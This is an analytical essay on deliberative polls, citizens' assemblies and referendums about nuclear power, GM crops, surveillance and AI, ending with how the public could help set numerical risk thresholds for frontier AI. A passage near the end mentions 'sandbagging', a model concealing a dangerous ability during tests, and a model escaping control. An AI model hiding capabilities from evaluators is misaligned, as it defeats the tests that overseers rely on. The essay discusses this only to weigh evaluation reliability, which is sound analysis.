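The best evidence comes from the deliberative polls of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, directed by James Fishkin. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Meta, the owner of Facebook, commissioned in October 2023. Participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals about chatbots, such as whether chatbots should act like humans and whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with them. The researchers measured knowledge as well as opinion. They also surveyed 1,108 volunteers who were not invited to the event, to check whether opinion would have changed anyway.

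The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by four to nine percentage points in each country, for instance from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States. But the statement that gained the most support overall was that chatbots copy biases from their training data, so participants did not simply become less critical. The share of US participants who had used a chatbot also rose, from 59.5% to 71.3%, so some people may have come to see AI more positively because they had just tried it.

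Chang and colleagues say that their results hold for the general population of each country, which seems too strong. The polling firm YouGov recruited participants from people who had signed up to answer surveys, and only about 9% of those it interviewed took part. The 59.5% share who had already used a chatbot also seems high compared with a Pew Research Center survey from the same summer, in which only 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. The researchers weighted the sample by age, sex and education, but that does not correct for an interest in chatbots.

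These results contrast with GM Nation?, whose small groups became more worried about GM crops as they studied them. The reason may be that AI was more useful to the people discussing it, since most already used it, while people in Britain in 2003 had little use for GM maize. But everyone who measured a shift towards AI also had some interest in its success. Meta sells it, EPFL develops it, and the Belgian presidency wanted it to make European industry more competitive. These interests do not show that they skewed the discussion, and critics of AI have not published a comparable before-and-after survey. A better opinion of AI also does not imply a lower estimate of its risks, because someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still fear what its successors might do.

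Stanford's later polls covered only practical uses of AI. In *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people in work, health care and housing. The law does not cover generative AI, so it has little bearing on frontier models. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners in the forum on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. About a quarter of the participants in the Taiwan poll were practitioners, according to figures in a speech transcript on SayIt, so they were not a sample of the general public.

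### The bodies that took up catastrophic risk

The AI Risk Inquiry, run by the Canadian peace group Project Save the World, met over five weeks, and Peace Magazine published its conclusions as *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026). The members discussed at length whether developers know enough to keep AI under human control. They agreed that developers would ideally pause until they had changed the basic design of their systems to put human safety first, but judged a pause unrealistic because AI was already in use in so many important projects. They supported international "red lines" that no AI developer may cross, though they noted that the existing proposal was vague about what it would forbid.

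The members disagreed about open weights, which means publishing a model's internal parameters so that anyone can download and run it. Some favoured it because it spreads power. Others shared the concern of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that it could help people make dangerous viruses. The members acknowledged this disagreement about risk instead of adopting a compromise.

Peace Magazine does not say how many members the group had or how the organisers chose them, and there is no record of what the members thought beforehand. Several recommendations, such as a global citizens' assembly on AI, look like the views of people who already cared about the subject. The group seems closer to a study circle than to a mini-public, and its conclusions are poor evidence of what randomly chosen citizens would say.

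A better test may come from the Odyssean Institute, which designed its process for existential and catastrophic risks. Experts mapped the risks of AI in February 2026, and a National Citizens' Assembly in the United Kingdom was to deliberate on their findings until November. The results do not seem to be public yet. Having experts map the risks first gives citizens material that the Swiss members lacked, but it also lets the experts decide which dangers the assembly discusses. The conclusions will therefore depend on how wide a range of experts the institute chose.

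The one-day Edinburgh event brought together people from government, the health service, finance, universities and the public. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that the event recommended a permanent British citizens' assembly on AI. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a global assembly to decide how fast frontier AI should advance.

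### Forty-one votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and most other online services. The count comes from CNBC, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026) reports that 13 of the measures would have helped data centres or expressed support for them, although CNBC described all 41 as restrictions.

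| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | All passed |
| Partial ban | 12 | All passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | All passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | All passed |
| Advisory vote against data centres | 2 | Both passed |
| Advisory vote for data centres | 7 | All failed |
| Permission for sites or support for a project | 6 | All failed |
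| Review of certain developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Failed |

Voters approved 27 of the 28 restrictions on data centres and rejected all 13 measures in favour of them. A tendency to answer Yes whatever the question can't explain these results, because opponents of data centres had to vote Yes in some towns and No in others. Six local votes earlier in the year had also gone against data centres.

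Most voters were probably thinking about their own neighbourhood. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, names utility bills, water use and air pollution as the main complaints. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres at almost every door. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds land use and local control. The measures themselves also reflect local concerns. Grove City, Ohio, for example, now requires a public vote on very large developments, which Bonatesta describes as those that use over 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or half a million gallons of water daily. These are risk limits of a kind, and ordinary voters approved them, but they limit a development's use of land, power and water and would apply equally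 to a steelworks.

The votes are therefore weak evidence about AI risk. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can still vote against a data centre because of the electricity bill. People who fear that AI will escape human control can also vote for one, if they think a ban in Ohio would only move the building to Indiana. Nobody has published a post-vote survey that separates these motives. The places that voted were also not typical, since citizens started more than half of the measures and probably do so where opposition is already strong. Opposition does extend well beyond these towns. McDowell News' *Data center politics* reports a Gallup survey this year in which about 71% of American adults opposed data centres in their area, but that question was also about local building rather than AI risk.

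## What the cases show together about calibration and framing

The assemblies and votes on AI produced almost no estimates of how likely a harm was, and the older cases produced only a few more. The table applies the five indirect tests to all the cases. A dash means no usable evidence.

| Case | Factual knowledge | Agreement with expert estimates | Later events | Wording, options and timing | Stability |
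|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, nuclear, 1978 | — | — | Reactor never ran | Chancellor's future tied to the vote | Moved towards opening, then away after Chernobyl |
| Sweden, nuclear, 1980 | — | — | No serious accident (weak evidence) | Three options, several majorities | Most wanted new reactors by 2022 |
| Italy, nuclear, 1987 and 2011 | — | — | Plants closed or never built | Both votes followed accidents | Same answer 24 years apart |
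| Switzerland, nuclear, 1979–2017 | — | — | No serious accident (weak evidence) | Pause passed and exit failed on the same day | Exit won 47%, 34%, then 46% |
| Taiwan, nuclear, 2018–2026 | — | — | Too early | Results followed turnout | About 60% in favour on both election days |
| Japan, nuclear, 2012 | Small gain | — | — | No option to expand | Public still wanted a phase-out in December |
| South Korea, nuclear, 2017 | Large gain | — | Too early | Reactors already partly built | Public wanted new plants by 2026 |
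| South Australia, waste, 2016 | — | Matched reviewers on the forecast | Plan dropped | No neutral question tested | — |
| Switzerland, genes, 1998 and 2005 | Poor on details | Feared crops more than researchers did | Researchers found no harm by 2012 | Crop ban passed once medicine was left out | Parliament extended the ban five times |
| Britain, GM Nation?, 2003 | — | Both saw gaps on long-term effects | No harm from the food found by 2016 | 13% "support", 27% "acceptable" | Opposition fell 20 points in months |
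| Oregon, GM labels, 2014 | Gain for readers of panels' statements | — | No harm from the food found by 2016 | — | Support fell steeply in one campaign |
| Britain, embryo jury, 2022 | — | — | — | Asked only whether to consider a change | — |
| Netherlands, surveillance, 2018 | Each side knew its own points | — | Neither fears nor promises borne out by 2021 | One-sided text erased a 20-point lead | — |
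| Switzerland, surveillance and e-identity, 2016–2025 | — | — | Court ruled against cable searches | Redesign of the e-identity added 15 points | — |
| SurPRISE summits, 2014 | — | — | — | 46% support, 35% accept the intrusion | — |
| Biometrics Council, 2020 | — | — | — | — | Members still wanted new laws in 2022 |
| AI assemblies, 2023–2026 | Rarely tested | — | Too early | Speakers probably shaped the proposals | — |
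| American data-centre votes, 2026 | — | — | Too early | Same view under Yes and No wording | — |

Only three of the eighteen rows have an entry for agreement with expert estimates, and two of those concern GM crops and food, where researchers could study years of harvests and meals. Many more rows have an entry for wording, but most of these entries compare different questions, which people can sensibly answer differently. Only the Dutch entry comes from an experiment that randomly assigned people different texts.

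### Learning and changing one's mind

Beyond these cases, Theuwis, van Ham and Jacobs combined 100 quantitative studies from 1980 to 2020 and found that mini-publics change participants' views on policy and improve their knowledge and reasoning skills. Voting in a referendum also seems to raise knowledge, but this finding is preliminary because few studies cover it.

People who volunteer may be keener to learn than those who refuse, so part of any gain in knowledge may reflect who took part. Lisbon's citizens' assembly partly avoids this problem, because researchers could use the random draw of its members as a natural experiment. Two full days of meetings raised members' political knowledge, according to *The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes*. In *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, Veri and Niemeyer (2025) found better reasoning across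 22 mini-publics where organisers combined group-building exercises at the start with long deliberation.

Changes of opinion are harder to interpret. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed two online deliberative polls run with Meta, one in 32 countries in 2022 and the 2023 poll on chatbots. Both had a comparison group that only answered the surveys. For every pair of respondents, the paper checked whether the one who gave the higher score the first time still did so the second time. Its measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 if every pair keeps its order and 0 if half of the pairs swap.

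On the median question in 2022, about 65% of pairs kept their order among people who only filled in the surveys (τ = 0.296), compared with 62% among those who deliberated (τ = 0.248). In 2023 the figures were about 69% and 66%. The gap was small, but the deliberators' order changed more on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of 44 in 2023.

Most of the reshuffling therefore happened without deliberation. People gave noticeably different answers when they were simply asked again, which suggests that many had no settled view. Opinions on nuclear power may be firmer, since the metaverse and chatbots were new subjects. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra reshuffling reflects genuine reconsideration. That's plausible, but careless answers would also reshuffle people, and people may well answer carelessly at the end of a long event.

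The same researchers studied what changes a group's views, using a 2021 event with 617 participants from 38 American colleges and universities. A language model rated 6,232 statements for how far they supported each proposal, how well speakers justified them and how new they were. In rooms where statements averaged half a point more supportive (on a scale from 0 to 2), members moved about 0.8 points further towards the proposal (on a scale from 0 to 10), and those who said nothing about it moved about 0.6 points further. The link was stronger where speakers justified their views, while new arguments made no detectable difference.

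"Justified" here meant that the speaker gave examples or anecdotes, whether or not they were typical. One vivid example is a poor guide to how often rare accidents happen, so an argument that persuades a small group could also mislead it. The late speech at the South Korean forum about the Wolseong plant's neighbours was an argument of this kind.

People are also bad at noticing when their own views change. *Awareness of opinion change* (2024) compares what participants in two Finnish mini-publics said about their views with the answers they gave before and after. In one of these events, 135 people discussed whether Finland should build a sixth nuclear reactor. Participants mostly noticed a change only if they had switched sides, and they did not recognise moves towards a more extreme view. This is a reason to give less weight to the claim by nearly three quarters of GM Nation? respondents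 that their views had stayed the same.

What jurors learn does little for the public unless people read what the jury wrote. Leino, Jäske and Setälä (2025) tested this in *Mini-Public's Statements and Media as Transmitters of Deliberative Judgments*, using a jury of 33 people on forest policy in Finnish Lapland. They randomly assigned residents to receive the jury's statement, a news story about it, or nothing. The statement raised readers' factual knowledge. The news story, which concentrated on three proposals and left out the jury's account of the background, had mixed effects on knowledge and seems to have made forest management look less legitimate.

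### Do groups go to extremes?

Sunstein (1999) argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans. If most members start out worried about a technology, they will mainly hear reasons to worry, and they will win approval by agreeing with the others. If he is right, a mini-public could exaggerate its members' first impressions of a risk and present the result as a considered judgement.

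*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) tested the idea with 63 people in Colorado. Separate groups from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. But the researchers put like-minded people together on purpose, which organisers of mini-publics try to avoid.

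Deliberative polls mix people by assigning them to groups at random. In 21 such polls, 372 small groups discussed various issues, giving 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue. The group's average opinion moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45% of cases. Members' opinions became more alike in about 60% of cases, but by a tiny amount on average. Groups moved towards the views of their male, richer or better-educated members slightly less than half the time. These figures come from people who run deliberative polls, which is a reason for some caution, but the sample is far larger than the one from Colorado.

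*Deliberation and polarization* (Caluwaerts et al., 2023) reviewed 80 studies of all kinds of group discussion. Of the 67 that found an effect, 29 reported more polarisation and 31 reported less. The design of the discussion made a large difference, as the next table shows. The remaining studies in each row were inconclusive.

| Type of discussion | Studies finding more polarisation | Studies finding less |
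|---|---|---|
| With a facilitator | 24% | 52% |
| Without a facilitator | 56% | 16% |
| Mixed groups | 26% | 55% |
| Groups of similar people | 64% | 27% |

These percentages do not prove that facilitators prevent polarisation. Political scientists, who tend to use facilitators and mixed groups, mostly reported less polarisation, while social psychologists mostly reported more. Researchers in each field may also find it easier to publish results their colleagues expect. In the 2022 poll that Goyal and colleagues studied, opinions moved further apart on 39% of questions, although the event had the recommended features.

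A group can move to an extreme without making a mistake. If it starts by underestimating a danger, it should become more worried as it learns, and none of this research checks the opinions against a known probability. Lindell (2023) notes in *Internal dynamics at work* that some theorists see polarisation as people finding out what they really want. She also describes a Finnish experiment in which groups discussing immigration turned against immigrants, partly because few immigrants were present. That supports including people with a direct stake, as the embryo-editing jury did, but it doesn't support filling the whole jury with them.

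### What closures and accidents have cost

When a reactor is blocked, the accidents it might have had can't be counted, but pollution from the power station that replaces it can be measured. In the years after Fukushima, German politicians closed more than half of the country's nuclear capacity without a referendum. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimate that the closures cost €3 to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They used machine learning and hourly data on power stations to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open.

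The estimate has changed a good deal. Jarvis and colleagues' 2019 working paper put the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out at about $12 billion a year, more than any saving from avoided accidents and waste. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* reported the paper's figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year. The published estimate is at least a quarter lower, which shows how much such numbers depend on the model, even when the same researchers produce them.

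Jarvis and colleagues conclude that politicians would have had to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to justify the closures. The closures cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or roughly €300 million to €800 million for each of about ten reactors. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then about €175 billion. If a German accident cost the same, then even at the lower estimate of closure costs, closing a reactor would pay for itself only if its yearly chance of an accident were at least about 1 in 600. If an accident in the middle of Europe cost €1 trillion, that threshold would fall to about 1 in 3,300. The case for closure therefore depends as much on the size of the loss, which nobody knows well, as on the probability.

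In Japan the damage came instead from higher electricity prices. Prices rose when the country shut down its reactors after Fukushima, and people heated their homes less. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi compared price rises and winter deaths across 21 large cities and estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014, slightly more than the 1,232 they attributed to the evacuation. The cities held only 28% of the population, so the national figure was probably higher.

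Radiation itself killed few people at Fukushima, and the government has linked one worker's death from cancer to it. Chernobyl killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months. Estimates of later cancer deaths include about 4,000 among the most exposed people, from a report by UN agencies, and about 16,000 across Europe. These figures depend on assumptions about the effects of very small doses, which are too slight to detect directly. Some environmental groups give much higher figures.

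Mainstream estimates put even Chernobyl's death toll far below the 100,000 or more deaths that over a quarter of Slovic's respondents expected in a disastrous year. A worse accident is possible, but these respondents probably overestimated the size of the harm by a wide margin.

### The experts' own predictions

Experts have a mixed record too, and their clearest error was in estimating how often accidents happen. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It listed chains of failures that could lead to a melt, gave each step a probability and multiplied them. That estimate can now be checked against experience, because the world's reactors have run for a combined total of about 20,000 years.

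| | Up to Fukushima, March 2011 | Up to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor-years | About 14,500 | About 20,000 |
| Core melts expected at 1 in 20,000 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Accidents with a core melt | 3, or 1 in 4,800 | 3, or 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors that melted | 5, or 1 in 2,900 | 5, or 1 in 4,000 |

The accidents are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, where three reactors melted. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the probability of three or more accidents by now would be about 8%. The prediction was therefore probably too optimistic, but three events are too few to prove it. They are statistically consistent with any rate between about 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 32,000. With some 430 reactors running, a rate of 1 in 20,000 means one accident about every 45 years, while 1 in 6,700 means one about every 15.

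The accident rate also depends on choices that look technical. Ending the count just after an accident gives a higher rate than ending it fifteen years later without another accident. The study covered two American reactor designs, so a critic could exclude Chernobyl, whose Soviet reactor worked differently. Another critic could include partial fuel melts, such as those at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, which would raise the rate.

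Counting reactors one by one assumes that they fail independently, and at Fukushima they did not. A single tsunami flooded the backup power supply of several reactors at once. The plant's design allowed for a wave of under 6 metres, but this one was about 14 metres high. In 2008 the owner's engineers had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. The company had not acted on this information, which would have raised the estimate, and no calculation of pump and valve failures would reveal that failing. This makes the distrust of operators that mattered so much in Japan and South Australia look more reasonable.

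Some experts had recognised the uncertainty early. In 1978 a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the Reactor Safety Study for the American nuclear regulator. The panel could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it thought the error margins were "greatly understated". The regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, about ten weeks before the Three Mile Island accident.

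Experts outside the reactor field have also been overconfident. In a 1970s test, seven leading geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before it collapsed. Each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges did. So when a lay group and an expert group disagree about the risk of a rare accident, the difference between their estimates measures the lay group's error only if the experts are right. The experts' figures are still the better starting point, because others can check and correct them, as the Lewis panel did.

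### How far wording and events move opinion

Framing effects are real, but their size varies a lot. When the psychologist Richard Klein and colleagues repeated Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem with more than 6,000 people in 2014, the effect was about half as large as in the original. In a wording experiment published in 1941, 62% of Americans said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a similar group wanted to forbid them. The two answers mean the same thing, but "forbid" sounds harsher. In a technology vote, a proposal to ban reactors could likewise get a different result from a proposal to stop allowing them.

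Presenting nuclear power as a climate measure also seems to raise acceptance. In a 2005 British survey, just over half of respondents would accept new nuclear stations if they helped to tackle climate change, but far fewer supported nuclear power without that condition. In a 2010 Australian survey, the largest group, 42%, was willing to accept nuclear power on these terms. By 2012, after Fukushima, the largest group was the 40% who were unwilling. These surveys did not randomly vary who was given the climate argument, so they can't isolate its effect. The condition also changes the question, because it asks people to assume that reactors would help.

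The next table compares shifts of different kinds, in percentage points of support.

| What changed | Shift |
|---|---|
| Disease problem: deaths instead of lives saved | 50 |
| Speeches: "forbid" instead of "not allow" | 16 |
| British GM survey, 2003: "acceptable" instead of "support" | 14 |
| Dutch surveillance experiment, 2017: arguments for the act removed | 11 |
| Swiss nuclear votes, 2016 and 2017: no closing dates | 12 |
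| Swiss nuclear votes, 1990: ten-year halt instead of an exit | 7 |
| Fukushima: fall in support across 47 countries | 8 |
| Fukushima: fall in support in Japan | 23 |

The Fukushima figures come from the polling network WIN-Gallup, which asked people a few weeks after the accident for their current opinions and their opinions before it. The Finnish mini-publics suggest that people remember their earlier opinions badly, so the true shifts may have been larger or smaller.

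Outside Japan, the accident moved opinion about as much as changing the options on a Swiss ballot did. Whoever drafts the question may therefore have as much influence as a disaster, and has it in every referendum. Critics of referendums usually worry about panic after a disaster. Shifts of 7 to 16 points could easily have reversed the votes in Austria, Oregon and the Netherlands, and the 2025 Swiss vote on electronic identity. They could not have reversed Italy's 2011 result, and probably could not have reversed the South Australian jury's two-thirds majority.

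### Lithuania, Bulgaria and Kazakhstan

The best documented nuclear votes may not be typical, so it is worth checking them against three that get less attention.

| Vote | Question | Yes | Turnout | Who called it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania, October 2012 | Build a new nuclear plant (advisory) | 35% | 53% | Parliament, on the opposition's proposal |
| Bulgaria, January 2013 | Develop nuclear power by building a new plant | 61% | About 20% | The opposition, by petition |
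| Kazakhstan, October 2024 | Build a nuclear plant | 71% | 64% | The president |

Two of the three went in favour of nuclear power, so the results in Austria and Italy do not show that voters generally reject it. Lithuania also fits a pattern from Switzerland and South Korea, where people treated existing reactors differently from new ones. In October 2008, about 90% voted to keep the old Ignalina plant running, although turnout of 48% fell just short of the required half. Four years later, almost two thirds rejected a new plant. The contrast has several possible causes, since Fukushima came between the two votes and a new plant would have cost billions, while the old one was already there.

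Bulgaria's Socialists wanted to revive a planned plant at Belene, which the government had cancelled in 2012. Parliament, where the governing party was the largest, removed Belene's name from the referendum question. Turnout was far below the roughly 60% needed to make the result binding, and a month later parliament confirmed that it would not build the plant. Because four out of five eligible voters did not vote, the 61% result is weak evidence of what Bulgarians as a whole thought of the risk.

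Kazakhstan's result is the weakest evidence of the three, despite its large majority. Voters had reason to be wary of nuclear power, because the Soviet Union tested hundreds of nuclear weapons there. But the authorities refused permission for opponents' rallies, and police detained activists before the vote. The ballot also did not specify who would build the plant, and in 2025 the government chose Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, to lead the project.

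Each of these votes took place because someone wanted it. Kreisky called Austria's vote when polls showed a comfortable lead for Yes, Sweden's parties used theirs to keep nuclear power out of an election, and opponents of a government forced the votes in Italy, Taiwan and Bulgaria. Slovenia's parliament called a referendum on a new reactor for November 2024 and cancelled it weeks before polling day. The record therefore leaves out decisions that politicians kept for themselves, as in Germany, and votes they avoided because they expected to lose.

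Fixed dates only partly limit this power. Switzerland votes on a published calendar, but its government still decides which proposals go on which date. Italy's fixed spring window for repeal referendums did not stop Berlusconi's government from trying to cancel the 2011 vote.

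## What the public could decide about frontier AI thresholds

Politicians and campaigners chose the question in nearly all of these votes, and their choice often mattered as much as the answer. In frontier AI, companies mostly choose both the question and the answer. They publish thresholds, which are limits that oblige them to add safeguards or stop once a model crosses them. The public has had almost no part in writing these limits, and it is unclear which part would suit it, because a threshold combines an estimate of a risk with a decision to accept it.

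### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Compute is easier to measure than danger but only roughly indicates it, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same compute.

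A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds that companies had published by 2025. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it can automate a whole cyberattack on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting the software flaws that attackers need.

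A risk threshold has to specify both a harm and its probability. Among the companies' frameworks, Meta's comes closest to doing this, because it starts from outcomes, such as an AI breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. But it gives no yearly probability for them. California's law defines the harm precisely, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident. But its only test of likelihood is whether the risk is "foreseeable and material", so two honest people could apply it to the same model and disagree.

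| Threshold | Who set it | What part the public had |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10²⁵ operations | EU legislators | Voters elect the parliament |
| California, 10²⁶ operations | State legislature | Voters elect it, and its expert advisers took written comments |
| OpenAI, "High" cyber capability | OpenAI | No vote or mini-public |
| Meta, cyber outcomes | Meta | No vote or mini-public |

The law also relies on limits that companies set for themselves. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires such a framework. Companies that commit to less in these frameworks therefore have fewer commitments they could violate.

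*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its score. The standard was demanding, but a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored 54%.

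All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate. They tended to use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Several judged their risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the whole industry. Most kept discretion over whether to pause development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Anthropic was the only company to describe something like an executive risk officer in detail, and it scored 75% for this. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere scored 25% for mentioning a similar role.

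Some of these companies have consulted the public, but on other matters. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* lists their projects. In 2023 Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles from about 1,000 Americans, and in some areas it gave less biased answers than the standard model. In 2025 it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries how they used its chatbot, Claude, and what they hoped for from it. Yet a small internal team, advised by a few outside experts and the model itself, wrote the new "constitution" for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026. OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to try out ways of gathering public views. None of these projects seems to have asked what probability of catastrophe should require a company to stop.

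Executives already make judgments about how much AI risk the public should accept. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recently said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. The objection seems right, though Altman at least stated the trade-off openly. A company that calls its risk "acceptable" without giving a number makes the same kind of choice less openly.

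### Taking a threshold apart

Experts and citizens can each contribute more if somebody first separates the parts.

| Part | What someone has to decide | Who is better placed |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Which outcomes count | Citizens, after experts explain what is possible |
| Probability | How likely the harm is | Experts |
| Acceptable level | How likely the harm may be | Citizens |
| Test | Which result shows that a model is near the limit | Experts |
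| Response | What the developer must then do | Experts on what works, citizens on what it may cost |

Suppose an assembly hears evidence and decides that the chance of an AI model enabling an attack that kills more than 10,000 people should stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. Five experts then estimate that chance for a new model. Their answers are 1 in 100,000, 1 in 50,000, 1 in 20,000, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,000.

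| Way of combining the estimates | Result | Is the model within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of experts | Three of five are below the limit | Yes |
| Middle estimate | 1 in 20,000 | Yes |
| Average | About 1 in 3,900 | No |
| Highest estimate | 1 in 1,000 | No |

Deciding whether the company may release the model also requires a rule for combining the experts' estimates before comparing them with the citizens' limit. Averaging them makes sense to someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. But the most worried expert's estimate makes up nearly four fifths of the average, so whoever picks the panel could decide the outcome by adding one pessimist. Choosing a rule means deciding whether it is worse to hold back a safe model or to release a dangerous one. That depends on values, so an assembly could choose the rule too. It would have to do so before seeing the estimates,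 or members would be tempted to pick the rule that gives the result they want.

The limit also needs a scope, either each model or the whole industry. If twelve companies each run a model with a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, every model is well within the limit, but the combined risk is about 1 in 1,700, six times the limit. A limit for the whole industry would require someone to divide it among competitors, and a company that entered late might get no share.

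Tests complicate the estimate because none measures a yearly probability directly. Suppose experts see a 20% chance that the model can really help an attacker. The risk would be 1 in 2,000 a year with that ability and 1 in 200,000 without it, so the overall risk is about 1 in 9,600, just over the limit. The developer then runs a test that catches nine in ten dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 2.4%, and the risk to about 1 in 59,000. If the test catches only half of dangerous models, a pass lowers the risk to only about 1 in 17,000. Stelling and colleagues mention "sandbagging", in which a model conceals a dangerous ability during tests. If models do this, the true catch rate could be much lower than the developer thinks.

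Someone must also decide what happens if the model fails. Keeping it inside the company would prevent outsiders from using it for attacks, but thieves could still steal it and it could still escape control. Stopping its training would prevent more of these harms but also give up more of the benefits.

### How Britain put numbers on nuclear risk

Britain has already tried to set such limits for an unpopular technology. From 1983 to 1985, a public inquiry led by the lawyer Frank Layfield examined plans for Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor on the Suffolk coast. It sat for 340 days, and objectors could question the industry's experts. Layfield recommended approval. But he also thought that judgements of risk should be based on public opinion, and that people had too little information to understand how the national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), made those judgements. He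 asked the HSE to publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable.

The HSE published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988, invited comments, and issued a revised version in 1992. The figures below are a person's yearly chance of dying from the activity.

| Risk of death per year | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Intolerable in normal circumstances |
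| Between these limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable only if the operator reduces the risk as far as reasonably practicable |
| Below about 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

For new nuclear stations, the 1992 version used a stricter public benchmark of 1 in 100,000. The HSE based the upper limits on risks that people already lived with. Each year, the most exposed workers in dangerous industries had about a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, and the average person had about a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying on the roads.

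The HSE called these risks "tolerable" rather than "acceptable" because people may put up with a risk for its benefits without being content with it, as long as they trust someone to control it. The middle band is the most useful idea for AI because the estimates for a frontier model will often fall on both sides of any single limit. A middle band requires the developer to keep reducing the risk, rather than giving only a yes or no.

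The public's part was modest. HSE officials chose the limits and invited written comments on a technical document, a process that mostly attracts people who already follow the subject. Nobody put the limits to a vote or a randomly selected panel. Still, the order of events was good. Objectors raised the question in public, an independent inspector took it up, and the regulator had to publish its reasoning and then listen to criticism of it.

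The numerical limits can't simply be applied to AI. A 1 in 10,000 yearly risk to the person living nearest to a plant affects a few people, who could move away. If the harm is human extinction, the same individual risk applies to 8 billion people, an average of 800,000 deaths a year, and nobody can move away. The HSE needed a separate rule for large accidents. In its 2001 guidance, it called an accident killing 50 or more people intolerable if the estimated chance was above 1 in 5,000 a year. California's law on frontier AI describes almost the same harm but gives no probability.

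### What surveys have asked, and what they haven't

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked people what yearly probability of an AI catastrophe they would accept. The available polls cover policies. In a Wall Street Journal poll that Austin cites, 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data-centre construction so that the country could put safeguards in place. The second question, like the Austrian ballot of 1978, combines two things, so someone who objects only to a nearby data centre could say yes. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, found in autumn 2025 that 64% of Americans wanted superhuman AI either never built or not built until it was proven safe and controllable. But "proven safe" could mean a risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens’ Assemblies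 in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indicators of what the public thinks of a proposal.

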